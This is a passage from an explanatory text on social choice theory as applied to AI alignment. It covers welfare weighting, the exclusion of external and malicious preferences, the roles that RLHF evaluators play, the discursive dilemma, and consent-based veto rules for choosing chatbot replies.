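Even full comparability doesn't provide enough information to weigh welfare against other concerns using a fixed penalty. Suppose a designer adds up everyone's utilities and subtracts 5 from any option that coerces people. A coercive option with a total of 20 then scores 15 and loses to a free one with a total of 17. If we multiply all the utilities by 10, the coercive option wins by 195 to 170. Under full comparability, the rescaled utilities are equivalent to the originals, so the result shouldn't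 change. A fixed penalty makes sense only if we have some independent measure of the size of a unit of welfare. A developer who subtracts a fixed number of points for each privacy violation assumes that such a measure exists.

Without a fixed scale for measuring welfare, Roberts finds that other facts can affect the result only by changing how much each person counts. Suppose a coercive option gives the coerced person a utility of 4 and another person 10, while a free option gives both of them 6. With equal weights, the coercive option has the higher average, 7 against 6. If the coerced person gets three-quarters of the weight, the coercive option's average falls to 5.5 and the free option wins. But if the coercive option gave both people 7, its average would be 7 whatever the weights, so the coercion could not change the result. If we can compare people's gains but not their levels of welfare,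 we cannot adjust the weights for coercion at all, because they have to be the same for every option.

A designer can avoid the problem by excluding options that violate rights before aggregation starts. D'Aspremont and Gevers's definition of the set of options allows for this. The designer then doesn't need an exchange rate between rights and welfare, but somebody has to decide beforehand which rights to protect, and the exclusion applies however much welfare is at stake.

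### Preferences over other options, and what is available

Fleurbaey extends the idea of an informational basis well beyond utilities. His list includes the following kinds of information, and there are arguments both for using and for ignoring each.

| Information | A reason to use it | A reason to ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences over options other than the two under comparison | They can show whether anyone envies another person's share | If we already have a complete measure of each person's welfare, they add nothing |
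| Features of the options other than utility | Two options with equal utilities may differ in whether they respect rights | Nobody is better off under either option |
| Facts for which people are responsible | Outcomes matter as well as opportunities | What people do with a fair share is their own business |
| The situation of people whom the choice doesn't affect | A group's poverty relative to everyone else may matter | The people concerned should decide |
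| Which options are feasible | What counts as fair may depend on what is scarce | One ranking could serve whatever the available supplies |

The first row matters because it offers a way around Arrow's theorem that doesn't require comparing people's welfare. Fleurbaey imagines two ways to divide 11 units of each of two goods between Ann and Brian.

| | Ann's share | Brian's share | Ann's utility | Brian's utility |
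|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 and 6 | 7 and 5 | 20 | 24 |
| y | 5 and 7 | 6 and 4 | 24 | 20 |

If a rule is anonymous and uses only these utilities, it must treat x and y as equally good. But suppose that both people value the second good three times as much as the first. Measured in units of the first good, each share under x is then worth 22 to either of them, so neither envies the other. Under y, Ann's share is worth 26 and Brian's only 18, so Brian would rather have hers. If both instead value the first good three times as much as the second, y is the envy-free option. The utilities in the table are consistent with either case. To tell the cases apart, we need to know what Ann and Brian would think of swapping shares, which would produce an outcome that is neither x nor y.

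The economist Elisha Pazner proposed a rule that uses this kind of information. For each person, it finds the fraction of the total supply that she would consider just as good as her share, then picks the option whose lowest fraction is highest. When the second good is more valuable, the total supply is worth 44. Ann and Brian each have the equivalent of half of it under x, but Brian has only 41 percent under y, so the rule picks x. With the opposite tastes, it picks y. The rule compares the value of people's shares, as each person judges her own, not their happiness. It suits people who think individuals are responsible for how much satisfaction they get from what they have.

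Rules like Pazner's have a drawback. Fleurbaey shows that a rule that respects the Pareto principle can avoid Arrow's theorem only by giving up at least one of three restrictions: using only people's own rankings, ignoring their preferences over unavailable options, and ignoring which options are available.

He thinks the last is often worth giving up. Suppose Ann considers 10 units of bread as good as 6 of water, and 12 of bread as good as 8 of water. Brian considers 8 of bread as good as 12 of water, and 6 of bread as good as 10 of water. If there is only bread, giving Ann 10 and Brian 8 seems fairer than giving Ann 12 and Brian 6. By Pareto indifference, giving Ann 6 units of water and Brian 12 must then be better than giving Ann 8 and Brian 10. A rule that ignored availability would keep this ranking even if there were only water, and so would prefer the less equal division.

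### When should some people count for more?

The welfarism theorem doesn't settle whether an AI system should give people unequal weights because of their attributes. Its proof uses options that differ in their other facts while leaving everyone equally well off, but someone's age or training is usually the same whichever option the group chooses. If we consider only attributes that no option changes, a rule can base weights on them and still satisfy all three conditions, along with the version of anonymity in which people swap attributes too. Each proposed reason for unequal weights therefore has to be judged on its own merits.

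**Expertise.** Suppose a pharmacist and two laypeople judge which of two chatbot replies gives the correct dose of a drug. The pharmacist is right 90 percent of the time, the laypeople are each right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right about 79 percent of the time, so following the pharmacist alone would be better. This is a good argument for giving experts more weight when the question has a correct answer and we can check people's records. It is much weaker when the question is whether a chatbot should be blunt with frightened patients, because knowing about drugs doesn't make the pharmacist's values count for more. Experts may also share interests or assumptions that other people don't, and whoever certifies them gains influence over the result.

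**Stakes.** In the earlier vote on a bus timetable, giving three votes to the commuter who would lose her only bus would reverse the result. Fleurbaey describes the principle of subsidiarity, which says that people unaffected by a decision may give advice but shouldn't have the power to decide. Weighting votes by stakes extends this principle by also considering how much the decision affects each person.

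People can exaggerate their stakes, so it is safer to use facts that others can check, such as whether someone has a car. If the rule already adds up comparable utilities, an extra weight would also count the commuter's larger loss twice. The case for these weights is therefore strongest when the rule has only votes or rankings. Even then, equal votes have the advantage that nobody has to judge how much other people's problems matter.

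**Under-sampled groups.** When a group is under-sampled, giving evaluators unequal weights can help treat people equally. Suppose a chatbot affects 6,000 people under 40 and 4,000 who are 40 or older. The developer recruits 100 evaluators to choose between replies R and S, but only 10 of them are in the older group. To correct for this, the developer divides each group's share of the stakeholders by its share of the evaluators. Each younger evaluator then gets a weight of 60/90, or two-thirds, and each older one gets a weight of 40/10, or 4.

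| Group | Stakeholders | Evaluators | Votes for R | Votes for S | Weight | Weighted votes for R | Weighted votes for S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 6,000 | 90 | 36 | 54 | 2/3 | 24 | 36 |
| Older | 4,000 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 8 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 44 | 56 | | 56 | 44 |

S wins the unweighted count, and R wins the weighted one. If the evaluators are typical of their groups, most stakeholders prefer R. The unweighted count treats evaluators equally but not stakeholders, because it has 15 votes for every thousand younger people and only 2.5 for every thousand older ones. With the weights, both groups have 10 votes per thousand. A rule that couldn't use evaluators' ages couldn't make this correction.

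The correction also makes the result depend on very few people. If two of the eight older evaluators who chose R had chosen S, the weighted count would have been 52 to 48 for S. Ten volunteers may not be typical of older people, and if they aren't, weighting them more heavily magnifies the error. The developer also has to choose which groups to weight by, and weighting by age may leave the sample badly skewed by language or religion.

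Recruiting 50 more older evaluators would be better than reweighting, since both groups would then have their proper share without weights. But the developer would still need to know people's ages to recruit them. For attributes such as religion or health, the law may limit collecting the data that either method needs.

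## Preferences about other people, including malicious ones

The liberal paradox arose because Paul and Rita each cared about how the other spent the evening. Preferences about what other people get or do are called external preferences. A rule that adds up utilities normally counts them along with personal preferences, which are about what happens to oneself. This is hard to accept when someone wants another person to suffer or go without.

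The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that merely knowing a small minority is there upsets them. Suppose that expelling 100 people would reduce each one's utility by 1,000 units and increase each majority member's by 1. Once the majority exceeds 100,000, expulsion increases total utility. The utilitarian R. M. Hare dismissed such cases as fantastic, because no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh their suffering. Chang replies that the desire doesn't have to be intense if enough people share it. Giving hostile preferences less weight doesn't solve the problem. If each counted for a tenth as much, expulsion would still increase the total once the majority exceeded a million.

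Chang also points to more ordinary decisions, such as whether to restrict immigration, where dislike of foreigners could decide a close case. The welfarists Kaplow and Shavell suggest that people may lose their prejudices if policy goes against those prejudices, which would raise welfare in the long run. They may be right, but most people would oppose the expulsion even if they were sure the prejudice would last.

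### Dworkin's argument from equality

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1977 that the only defensible form of utilitarianism counts personal preferences and ignores external ones. One of his examples was a law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant might favour this policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. The argument, which Chang quotes at length, runs roughly as follows:

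1. Utilitarianism is appealing because it treats each person's wishes on a par with everyone else's.
2. A decision treats the people who lose by it as equals only if it depends on what others want for themselves, and not on how much others like or respect them.
3. If a rule counts external preferences, its decisions can depend on how much people like or respect each other.
4. So the rule should count only personal preferences.

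Suppose there is one item to give away, which would benefit P by 5 or Q by 6. Two bystanders have no use for it, but they like P and would each gain 1 if he got it. If only personal preferences count, Q wins by 6 to 5. If the bystanders' preferences also count, P wins by 7 to 6 because he is better liked, even though Q has the stronger claim.

Dworkin called this "a form of double counting", since P's gain seems to enter the total once for P and again through his friends. But each friend's preference enters the total only once, like everybody else's. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart therefore suggested that ignoring external preferences is undercounting, and the legal scholar Edwin Baker called it half counting. Chang agrees that Dworkin's label begs the question, because it fits only if we have already decided these preferences shouldn't count. Dworkin later explained that he had meant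 the phrase only to summarise his argument.

The example with P and Q supports the argument's third premise, but the first is open to dispute. Harsanyi had derived utilitarianism from what self-interested people would choose if they didn't know their own desires or abilities. Someone in that position might turn out to be one of P's friends, and so would want the friends' gains to count. Chang grants this and prefers to start from an ideal observer who is equally concerned for everyone. He suggests that such an observer would give no weight to an interest that rests on unequal concern for others.

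The argument depends most on the second premise, which must allow other people's tastes to affect who wins in some cases. Suppose the item is a violin and the bystanders would each gain 1 from hearing P play it. Their preferences are now personal, and P again wins by 7 to 6. Chang accepts results like this because a taste for music favours talented musicians only incidentally. The listeners would be just as happy with anyone who played as well as P, whereas P's friends want P in particular to have it. This difference seems a good reason to ignore the friends' preferences when dividing scarce goods, because Q could win over the listeners by playing better but can't change whom P's friends love.

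In a second argument, from 1985, Dworkin imagined a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied, and Jews fewer, just because of who they are. A utilitarian believes that everyone's preferences count equally, so she must regard the Nazi's theory as false. Dworkin thought she would contradict herself if she then helped to satisfy the Nazi's preference.

Chang doubts that this is a contradiction. A utilitarian can argue against a theory and still count the satisfaction that people get from seeing it put into practice. But the best policy will then depend partly on how popular the false theory is, and she may have to make some people's lives worse to satisfy other people's beliefs. The argument that there is a contradiction also excludes preferences based on any rival to utilitarianism, including egalitarian theories that most people find far more attractive than Nazism.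 It doesn't exclude the preferences of P's friends, because those come from liking P and not from a theory.

### Harsanyi's exclusion of malice

Harsanyi at first excluded much less. In a chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), he left out "clearly antisocial preferences", such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought our moral obligations to other people rest on general goodwill and sympathy. Goodwill towards X gives me a reason to help him get what he wants, but it can't oblige me to help him hurt Y out of spite. Only a sadist's hostile wishes are excluded. He remains a member of the moral community, so his wish for food or rest still counts.

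This reasoning doesn't justify excluding affection. As Chang explains, Harsanyi originally treated concern for family and friends as part of a person's personal preferences, so he would have counted P's two friends. But he later agreed with Dworkin. In his 1992 paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he writes that even if external preferences remain part of a person's own utility, they should be left out of the social total. A mother's utility can then include her daughter's success, but the total counts only what the success is worth to the daughter.

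| What the person wants | Dworkin | Harsanyi's earlier view | Harsanyi in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item for herself | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| The item for her child or friend | Excluded | Counts | Excluded |
| Someone she hates to go without | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| The item to go to whoever morally ought to have it | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

Ng divides concern for others differently. Someone may be happier because another person is doing well, or she may want that person to do well without being any happier herself. Ng thinks happiness is what ultimately matters, so he would count the extra happiness but not the wish, because counting the wish would count the other person's welfare twice. If P's friends would each be 1 unit happier if he had the item, P wins by 7 to 6. If they would merely prefer him to have it, Q wins by 6 to 5.

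Ng's distinction would exclude much parental love. Harsanyi argues in the 1992 paper that parents make sacrifices mainly for their children's happiness, and that their own pleasure in doing so is secondary. Under Ng's distinction, only that pleasure would count. The distinction also doesn't solve the problem of malice, because a sadist's pleasure is happiness too. Excluding that pleasure would require a further reason, such as Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill.

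Anyone who excludes malicious preferences has to decide which ones are malicious. Harsanyi lists examples but gives no test. He mentions that the philosopher Leonard Nelson distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests without a clear formal criterion, and he leaves the problem for another occasion. Resentment, which is on his list, is especially hard to classify. Suppose a worker learns that a colleague earns more for the same job and wants the colleague's pay cut. Her employer may see this as envy, while she sees it as a demand for fair treatment. Whoever classifies her preference has considerable power over the collective decision.

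### What else an exclusion removes

Dworkin's broader exclusion avoids having to separate good external preferences from bad ones, but it removes many that seem valuable, such as parents' concern for their children. Leaving out a mother's wishes for her child may do little harm if the rule counts the child's interests directly. But an infant can't vote or rate a chatbot's replies, so if the profile contains only what adults report, the infant's interests can enter it only through adults' external preferences. The same is true of future generations and animals. Excluding external preferences is therefore safe only if everyone with standing has their interests represented in some other way.

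Excluding external preferences also removes the wish for justice. After Dworkin discussed a law school's admissions policy in The New York Review of Books, a reader, the lawyer Michael Winger, objected that any argument for a welfare programme or for charity must depend on external preferences. That is too strong, because if a payment is worth 8 to a poor person and costs taxpayers 5, it is a net gain on personal preferences alone. But if it is worth 8 and costs 10, it is a net loss, and the taxpayers' wish to help can't be counted in its favour.

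A designer could still support the payment with a rule that gives priority to the worst off. Concern for justice would then be part of the rule instead of the profile. But it would be the designer's idea of justice, and taxpayers who disagreed could not register that through their preferences.

Dworkin also excluded personal preferences that derive from external ones, such as an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang objects that a planner who followed this advice would have to ignore the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling, and would have a reason to make them recycle less. He quotes the economist Michael Hanemann's remark that nobody estimating the demand for fish before the Second Vatican Council proposed leaving out Catholics because they ate it out of duty.

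Chang would therefore count people's moral convictions when they shape what people want in their own lives, but not when they concern how others should live. For example, a religious user's wish that a chatbot show her no sexual content would count, but her wish that it show none to anybody would not. This seems better than Dworkin's version because it leaves people free to decide what matters in their own lives.

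It can still be hard to tell whether a preference is external. According to the Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference*, critics doubt that there is a clear line between personal and external preferences. Chang points out that Dworkin never specifies which goods someone can want for herself. If living among people of one's own race is such a good, then a wish for a segregated neighbourhood is a personal preference. To exclude it, Dworkin would need a narrower definition of these goods, and Chang suggests one limited to people's sensory or physical experiences.

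People whose preferences the rule excludes may complain that they aren't respected equally. One reply is that the rule applies to everyone. The preferences of P's friends don't count in his favor, but when those friends want something for themselves, the preferences of their rivals' friends don't count against them either. Still, the rule affects people unequally. It excludes most of what matters to a campaigner who has devoted her life to prison reform, but nothing that matters to a completely selfish person. This is a serious objection to excluding all external preferences, but a much weaker one to excluding only malicious ones, because a spiteful person still has a say about everything except hurting people for its own sake.

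### Preference laundering

The political theorist Robert Goodin uses the phrase "laundering preferences" for removing or correcting some preferences before aggregating them. He calls this an input filter. An output filter instead removes options, such as those that violate someone's rights.

Hostile preferences can still affect the choice among the options that an output filter allows. Suppose the constitution forbids a city to expel a minority, and the city has to decide where to build a waste plant. Prejudiced residents can push for the site next to the minority's homes. The city could rule out that site too, but then nobody could choose it for good reasons, such as lower cost. An input filter would count people's concern about cost and ignore their spite. Goodin adds that a state shows disrespect by counting humiliating preferences at all, even if they never win.

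He argues that laundering can be consistent with respecting people's preferences, if we also consider why they want things and what else they want. Some people may wish they weren't prejudiced, in which case ignoring their prejudice gives them what they want. People might also agree to give up their meddlesome preferences if everyone else does.

These arguments work for some people, but not for a contented bigot in a secure majority, who doesn't want to change and has little to gain from a truce. Goodin also argues that sadism itself implies a commitment to human dignity. He says a sadist enjoys humiliating a person more than kicking a dog only because people have a higher status, so the sadist implicitly prefers that public policy respect that status. This argument is ingenious but unconvincing, because a sadist could want everyone's dignity respected except his victims'.

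Goodin's remaining argument is that deciding to aggregate preferences commits us to certain principles. If we count people's preferences because we care about everyone, we can't consistently count a preference that denies some people any concern. This argument, which resembles Chang's reasoning, is the best of these, but it depends on why we are aggregating. Someone who sees aggregation mainly as a way to keep the peace may have a reason to count a bigot's preferences, because the bigot might fight over them.

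### Why a filter has to know people's motives

Suppose Dana and Eli live next to a hostel for refugees. Dana works nights, and noise from the hostel keeps her awake during the day. Eli hates refugees. Both would rather the city closed the hostel, and each would gain 4 units of utility if it did. A rule that uses only rankings has to treat their preferences the same way. So does a rule that uses utilities, even fully comparable ones, because Dana and Eli would gain the same amount.

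An input filter would count Dana's 4 units and exclude Eli's, which requires information about where the utility comes from. Chang accepts that a theory with such a filter is no longer welfarist in Sen's sense. Goodin replies that information about why people want things is still information about their utilities. They disagree mostly about words, because on either view the profile must contain more than one number per person for each option.

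The city could ask people for their reasons. But once residents learn that the city ignores hatred, Eli has an incentive to complain about noise too.

A better method might be to propose a third option, in which the hostel stays open but the city soundproofs it. Dana would probably find this about as good as closing the hostel, while Eli would find it about as bad as leaving the hostel alone. The city could use these answers to give Dana's wish to close the hostel more weight than Eli's. But using a third option this way violates independence. The evidence would also be imperfect, since someone who rejects soundproofing may be worried about traffic.

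Many people have mixed motives. A third neighbour might lose sleep and also dislike refugees, without knowing how much of her wish to close the hostel comes from each. Dworkin faced this problem when discussing pornography. He would allow people's distaste to justify limits on public displays, apparently because nobody can separate the moral condemnation in it from simple taste.

The city could learn more by reading residents' private messages, but it would have no right to do so just to decide whose complaints to count. An output filter doesn't require such information. If the refugees have a right to stay, the city can rule out closing the hostel without judging anyone's motives. The drawback is that Dana's reason for closing it has no more effect than Eli's.

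### Preferences that AI systems learn from choices

AI systems often learn about people from their revealed preferences, meaning the preferences their choices seem to show. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that these preferences lack the authority to determine how a system should behave, because people can prefer things that harm themselves or others.

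A system that corrected all of its users' factual mistakes would still need some way to deal with malice. In his 1992 paper, Harsanyi imagines a man called Ron who has pneumonia and chooses medication B, wrongly believing that it works better than A. Ron's informed preference, the one he would have if he knew the relevant facts and made full use of them, is for A, so a system that aims to satisfy informed preferences would recommend A. But better information may not change what a sadist wants, since he may understand exactly what he is doing. Harsanyi therefore excluded antisocial preferences even when they would survive full information and careful reasoning.

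In basic RLHF, the data record which of two replies an evaluator chose but not why. Suppose two evaluators prefer a reply that contains a joke about immigrants, one because she admires the wordplay and the other because she enjoys the contempt. Both choices push the reward model towards a higher score for the joke. The developer could ask evaluators to judge which reply is better for the person who asked, instead of which one they enjoy more, but it would be hard to check whether they did.

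The developer could also forbid demeaning replies with a written principle, like those in constitutional AI. This is an output filter, so it requires no information about the evaluators' motives. But their contempt could still influence which of the allowed replies the model chooses. For example, it could affect how sympathetically the model answers an immigrant's question about housing.

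## Own interests, moral judgments and consent

When evaluators compare two replies, the developer gets one click from each of them, and that click could express at least five different attitudes.

| What the answer expresses | A question that asks for it | How the answer could be mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Her own interest | Which reply would help you more? | She misjudges her own needs |
| A judgment of what is best overall | Which reply is better, all things considered? | Her moral reasoning is poor |
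| A judgment against a standard | Which reply follows the instructions more closely? | She misapplies the standard |
| A factual belief | Does this reply give the correct dose? | The dose is different |
| Acceptance | Could you accept a chatbot that gives this reply? | She doesn't understand what she is accepting |

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of preferences. Welfare preferences concern only a person's own welfare, while all-things-considered preferences also include moral and social concerns. Elicited preferences are whatever preferences a training method happens to collect. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers may be good evidence about their immediate welfare, but not about whether they think such a chatbot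 would be right.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that evaluators in RLHF mostly make "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments. Evaluators judge how good something is as a thing of a certain kind, such as a reply that follows instructions, rather than reporting their own welfare or overall view. Developers typically ask which reply is more helpful, harmless or truthful. An evaluator who hates long answers may therefore choose one because the guidelines reward thoroughness. If so, the people who wrote the guidelines have already decided much of the result.

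Wojtowicz and colleagues counted some people as worse off than under a coin toss. If those people were reporting what would benefit them, the system harms them. But if they were judging what makes a good reply, they may only disagree with the result, and a guarantee of minimum welfare isn't obviously the right response.

### Three roles for evaluators

Whether a developer may overrule her evaluators depends on why she consulted them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possible roles for evaluators. In the extension model, they stand in for a developer who lacks the time to judge every reply, so she can overrule them whenever she disagrees. In the evidence model, they know something she doesn't about the facts or the community's views. In the authority model, a representative group has the right to decide, and its decision gives the developer a reason to comply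 even when she thinks it is wrong.

Suppose 60 of 100 evaluators call a joke offensive. If their job is to apply company policy, the developer can check them against her own labels and treat the minority's answers as noise. If she wants to know what the community thinks, the 60 percent figure is the finding, and reducing it to "offensive" loses information. If the evaluators have authority, majority rule is a natural starting point, but it needs a moral defence.

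The roles also call for different quality checks. Developers often measure how much evaluators agree. Coyne points out that this makes sense when everyone is aiming at the same standard, but not when the group is supposed to represent a divided population. In the second case, a developer who dropped the evaluators with unusual answers would remove the minority she had set out to represent.

Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate questions and choosing the role that fits each, for example by asking people with medical knowledge about doses and a representative sample about offensiveness. Authority is the hardest role to fill. No single evaluator has authority, and a group has it only if the group is representative and the developer has agreed to be bound by it. Workers hired through an online marketplace seldom meet either condition.

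### When a majority is evidence

Suppose three people judge independently whether a reply gives the correct dose, and each is right 60 percent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. With nine such judges, the majority is right 73 percent of the time.

The calculation depends on the judges being independent and better than chance. If each is right 40 percent of the time, the majority of three is right 35.2 percent of the time, which is worse than asking one of them. Shared mistakes also remove much of the benefit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that correlated errors undermine panels of language models that evaluate other models' outputs. If two independent judges are each right 60 percent of the time and settle ties with a coin toss,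 their joint decision is also right 60 percent of the time. A panel of nine whose errors overlap so much that it is equivalent to two independent judges may therefore add very little.

None of this applies to the vote on the bus timetable. The commuter who stood to lose her only bus voted no, and she wasn't mistaken. Each of the three voted on whether the change suited her, so the result shows that it suits two of them and not the third. There may be a fact about which timetable produces more total welfare, but nobody was estimating it, and polling more commuters wouldn't bring the result closer to it.

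Adding up moral judgments as if they were welfare is a similar mistake. Suppose a council could answer disabled callers first on its phone line. Omar, who is disabled, would gain 5 units of welfare, while Nora and Pia would wait longer and lose 3 each, so total welfare would fall by 1. The council asks all three to rate the change. Omar and Pia report the effect on themselves, 5 and −3. Nora ignores her own wait and rates the change 2 because she thinks it is fair. The ratings add up to 4, which is neither the group's welfare nor its moral view. The sum leaves out Nora's loss and counts Omar's gain in both his rating and hers.

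Nora may well be right about fairness, and if she is, the council should give priority to people who are worse off. It could test her view by asking for her reasons. Dworkin and the later Harsanyi would leave her view out of the sum as an external preference, but the council can do that and still listen to her argument.

Judgments about harm are harder to classify. If most evaluators don't notice that an image demeans a minority, it will pass a majority vote. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing evaluators whom the harm affects most, or even following whoever objects most strongly. They reason that the people affected may know more about the harm, or that their claims may deserve priority. These justifications don't always support the same rule. An outsider who has learned the same facts should get the same weight if the justification is knowledge, but not if it is priority.

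### When the premises and the verdict disagree

Some judgments depend on others. Suppose a developer blocks a reply if and only if a layperson could follow its instructions and doing so would be dangerous. Three evaluators answer as follows.

| | Could a layperson follow it? | Would that be dangerous? | Block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator 2 | Yes | No | No |
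| Evaluator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each evaluator is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in courts. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) gives a version in which a majority of judges find that there was a valid contract and a majority find that the defendant broke it, but a majority also find him not liable.

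In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem, now called the discursive dilemma, affects not only majority voting but every procedure that meets certain natural conditions, as *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) explains. The main conditions are that the procedure treats all evaluators alike and decides every question by the same method, using only the answers to that question. This last requirement resembles Arrow's independence condition, and relaxing it is again the way to avoid the problem.

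*Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (2014) describes two simple solutions. The developer can have evaluators vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from the results, which here means blocking the reply, or have them vote only on the conclusion, which means allowing it. The first procedure excludes each evaluator's verdict from the informational basis, and the second excludes their reasons.

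Voting on the premises blocks everything that voting on the conclusion blocks, and sometimes more. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) notes that anything that passes a vote on the conclusion also passes when the group votes on the premises. A majority that wants to block must consist of people who accept both premises, so each premise has a majority too.

Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on which errors do more harm. Suppose each evaluator independently has a 60 percent chance of being right about each premise. When both premises are true, separate votes on the premises correctly block the reply 42 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a vote on the conclusion. But when both are false, votes on the premises wrongly block the reply 12 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a vote on the conclusion.

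Voting on the premises looks better if the premises are factual and a missed danger is much worse than a needless refusal. It also lets the developer give reasons for the block. It is harder to justify if the evaluators' role is to exercise authority, because it can impose a verdict that most of them reject. Evaluators could also manipulate the result. For example, Evaluator 2 could stop the block by falsely answering no to the first question.

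The dilemma is not rare. If three people answered both premises by tossing coins, it would arise in 6 of the 64 equally likely profiles, or about 9 percent of the time. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) cites a result by List that, as groups grow, the probability can approach either zero or one, depending on how the answers are distributed.

### What people are willing to accept

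A person may accept an option that she considers neither best for herself nor best overall, and a ranking doesn't show which options she would accept. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) therefore ask each person to give every option a utility and to mark the options she finds acceptable, which are all those above her own cutoff. Their rule then returns the set of options the group consents to. This set may contain every option or none, and a later process chooses from it.

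They propose three reasons to withhold consent from an option: too few people accept it, it disproportionately burdens a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

The simplest support requirement, a fixed threshold such as half the population, treats scattered, mild objections the same as the shared objection of a united minority. To protect such minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt a veto rule from the economist Hervé Moulin that gives each group blocking power in proportion to its size. A group that makes up a share *s* of the population can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and all prefer the same set of other options to it, with that set making up more than 1 − *s* of all the options. With ten options, 35 people out of 100 can block one if they all find it unacceptable and all prefer the same seven or more others.

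On its own, this veto can let through options that hardly anyone accepts, if the people who reject them agree on little else. Dong and colleagues favour a version that compares the size of the group with the number of people who accept the option, instead of with the whole population. If the other 65 people all accept it, the 35 now need to agree on only five better options. Once more than half the population rejects an option, they can block it without agreeing on a better one. Very small groups gain almost nothing, since 5 people against 95 have about the same power as 5 out of 100.

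The remaining step compares the options head-to-head. A person counts in favour of x over y if she accepts x but not y, or if she rejects both and prefers x. The rule keeps the options that can reach every other option through a chain of wins or ties. If there are options that everyone accepts, the rule keeps only those.

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five collections of data. One contained 319 cases in which people ranked four AI replies to an ethical prompt and could mark replies as unacceptable. In 50 of those cases, majority acceptance allowed a reply that the proportional veto would have blocked. In 52, the proportional veto allowed a reply that fewer than half accepted. The modified veto made neither error in any of the five collections. But in 175 of the 319 cases, at least one reply was acceptable to everyone, and in most of these, majority acceptance and both versions of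 the veto also allowed other replies. Combining the modified veto with a step that allows only unanimously accepted replies, when there are any, satisfies all three principles.

These results show that the failures occur outside contrived examples, though some of the "acceptance" was artificial. In the kidney allocation data, for instance, the researchers counted a recipient as acceptable to a person whenever her estimated utility was positive, although nobody had agreed to anything.

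People report utilities, but the recommended rules use only how each person ranks the options and which ones they find acceptable, so the rules need no common unit of welfare. Someone who accepts an option can't help to block it, so tolerant people have less power to block options than fussy ones. Dong and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully and leave incentives for later work.

Collective consent is also weaker than the consent a patient gives to surgery. Five people in a hundred can never block one of ten options alone, however much it harms them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a veto over a chatbot that copies their work. Since copyright holders may be a tiny minority, this veto would have to be based on a right rather than their numbers.

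### Does asking people avoid the moral question?

Developers may hope that by asking people they can avoid taking sides in moral disputes. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that this only moves the moral commitments elsewhere. (This is Kevin Baum, not the Baum who argued that designers can't hand over decisions about standing, though the two arguments are related.)

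Their main example is a content moderation system that has to decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child during the Vietnam War. Removing it fits norms about protecting children but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up conflicts with those norms but preserves the document and keeps public-domain material available. If the system counts considerations in favour, leaving the photograph up wins by two to one. If an option needs at least two considerations in its favour, only leaving it up is permissible. If a single consideration against an option rules it out, neither option is permissible.

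A designer who polls users instead of choosing between these methods must again make choices about standing, measurement and aggregation. For example, the designer has to decide whether to ask users about the verdict or about each consideration, and the discursive dilemma shows that this choice can determine the outcome. Baum and Slavkovik add that the group shouldn't make some decisions, such as whether a person's own phone blocks nudity.

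Like the earlier argument about standing, this one counts against claims of neutrality, but it is a weaker reason to think that moving the commitments gains nothing. Users who would resent a company's verdict on the photograph might accept a fair vote that went against them, and people who disagree about the photograph may still agree about who should have a say. Baum and Slavkovik want designers to state their assumptions and leave them open to challenge, not to give up social aggregation. Assumptions are easier to state and challenge with an explicit voting rule than with a reward model.

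### Asking for values and reasons

Another response is to collect richer information than preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that a preference doesn't record why someone holds it. If a person puts her career before her relationships, her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. When two groups disagree about free speech, preference rankings record the disagreement but not the arguments that might change somebody's mind.

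Written principles contain more information, but they can be vague. An earlier attempt to write a chatbot's principles with the public produced the statement that the AI "should be fun". People also contribute political slogans, which may express loyalty to a side more than a preference about what a chatbot should do.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, try to overcome both problems with a method called moral graph elicitation. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria for choosing that aren't merely instrumental. If you are picking a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend, wanting it to be open is instrumental, while wanting it to allow intimacy reflects something you care about.

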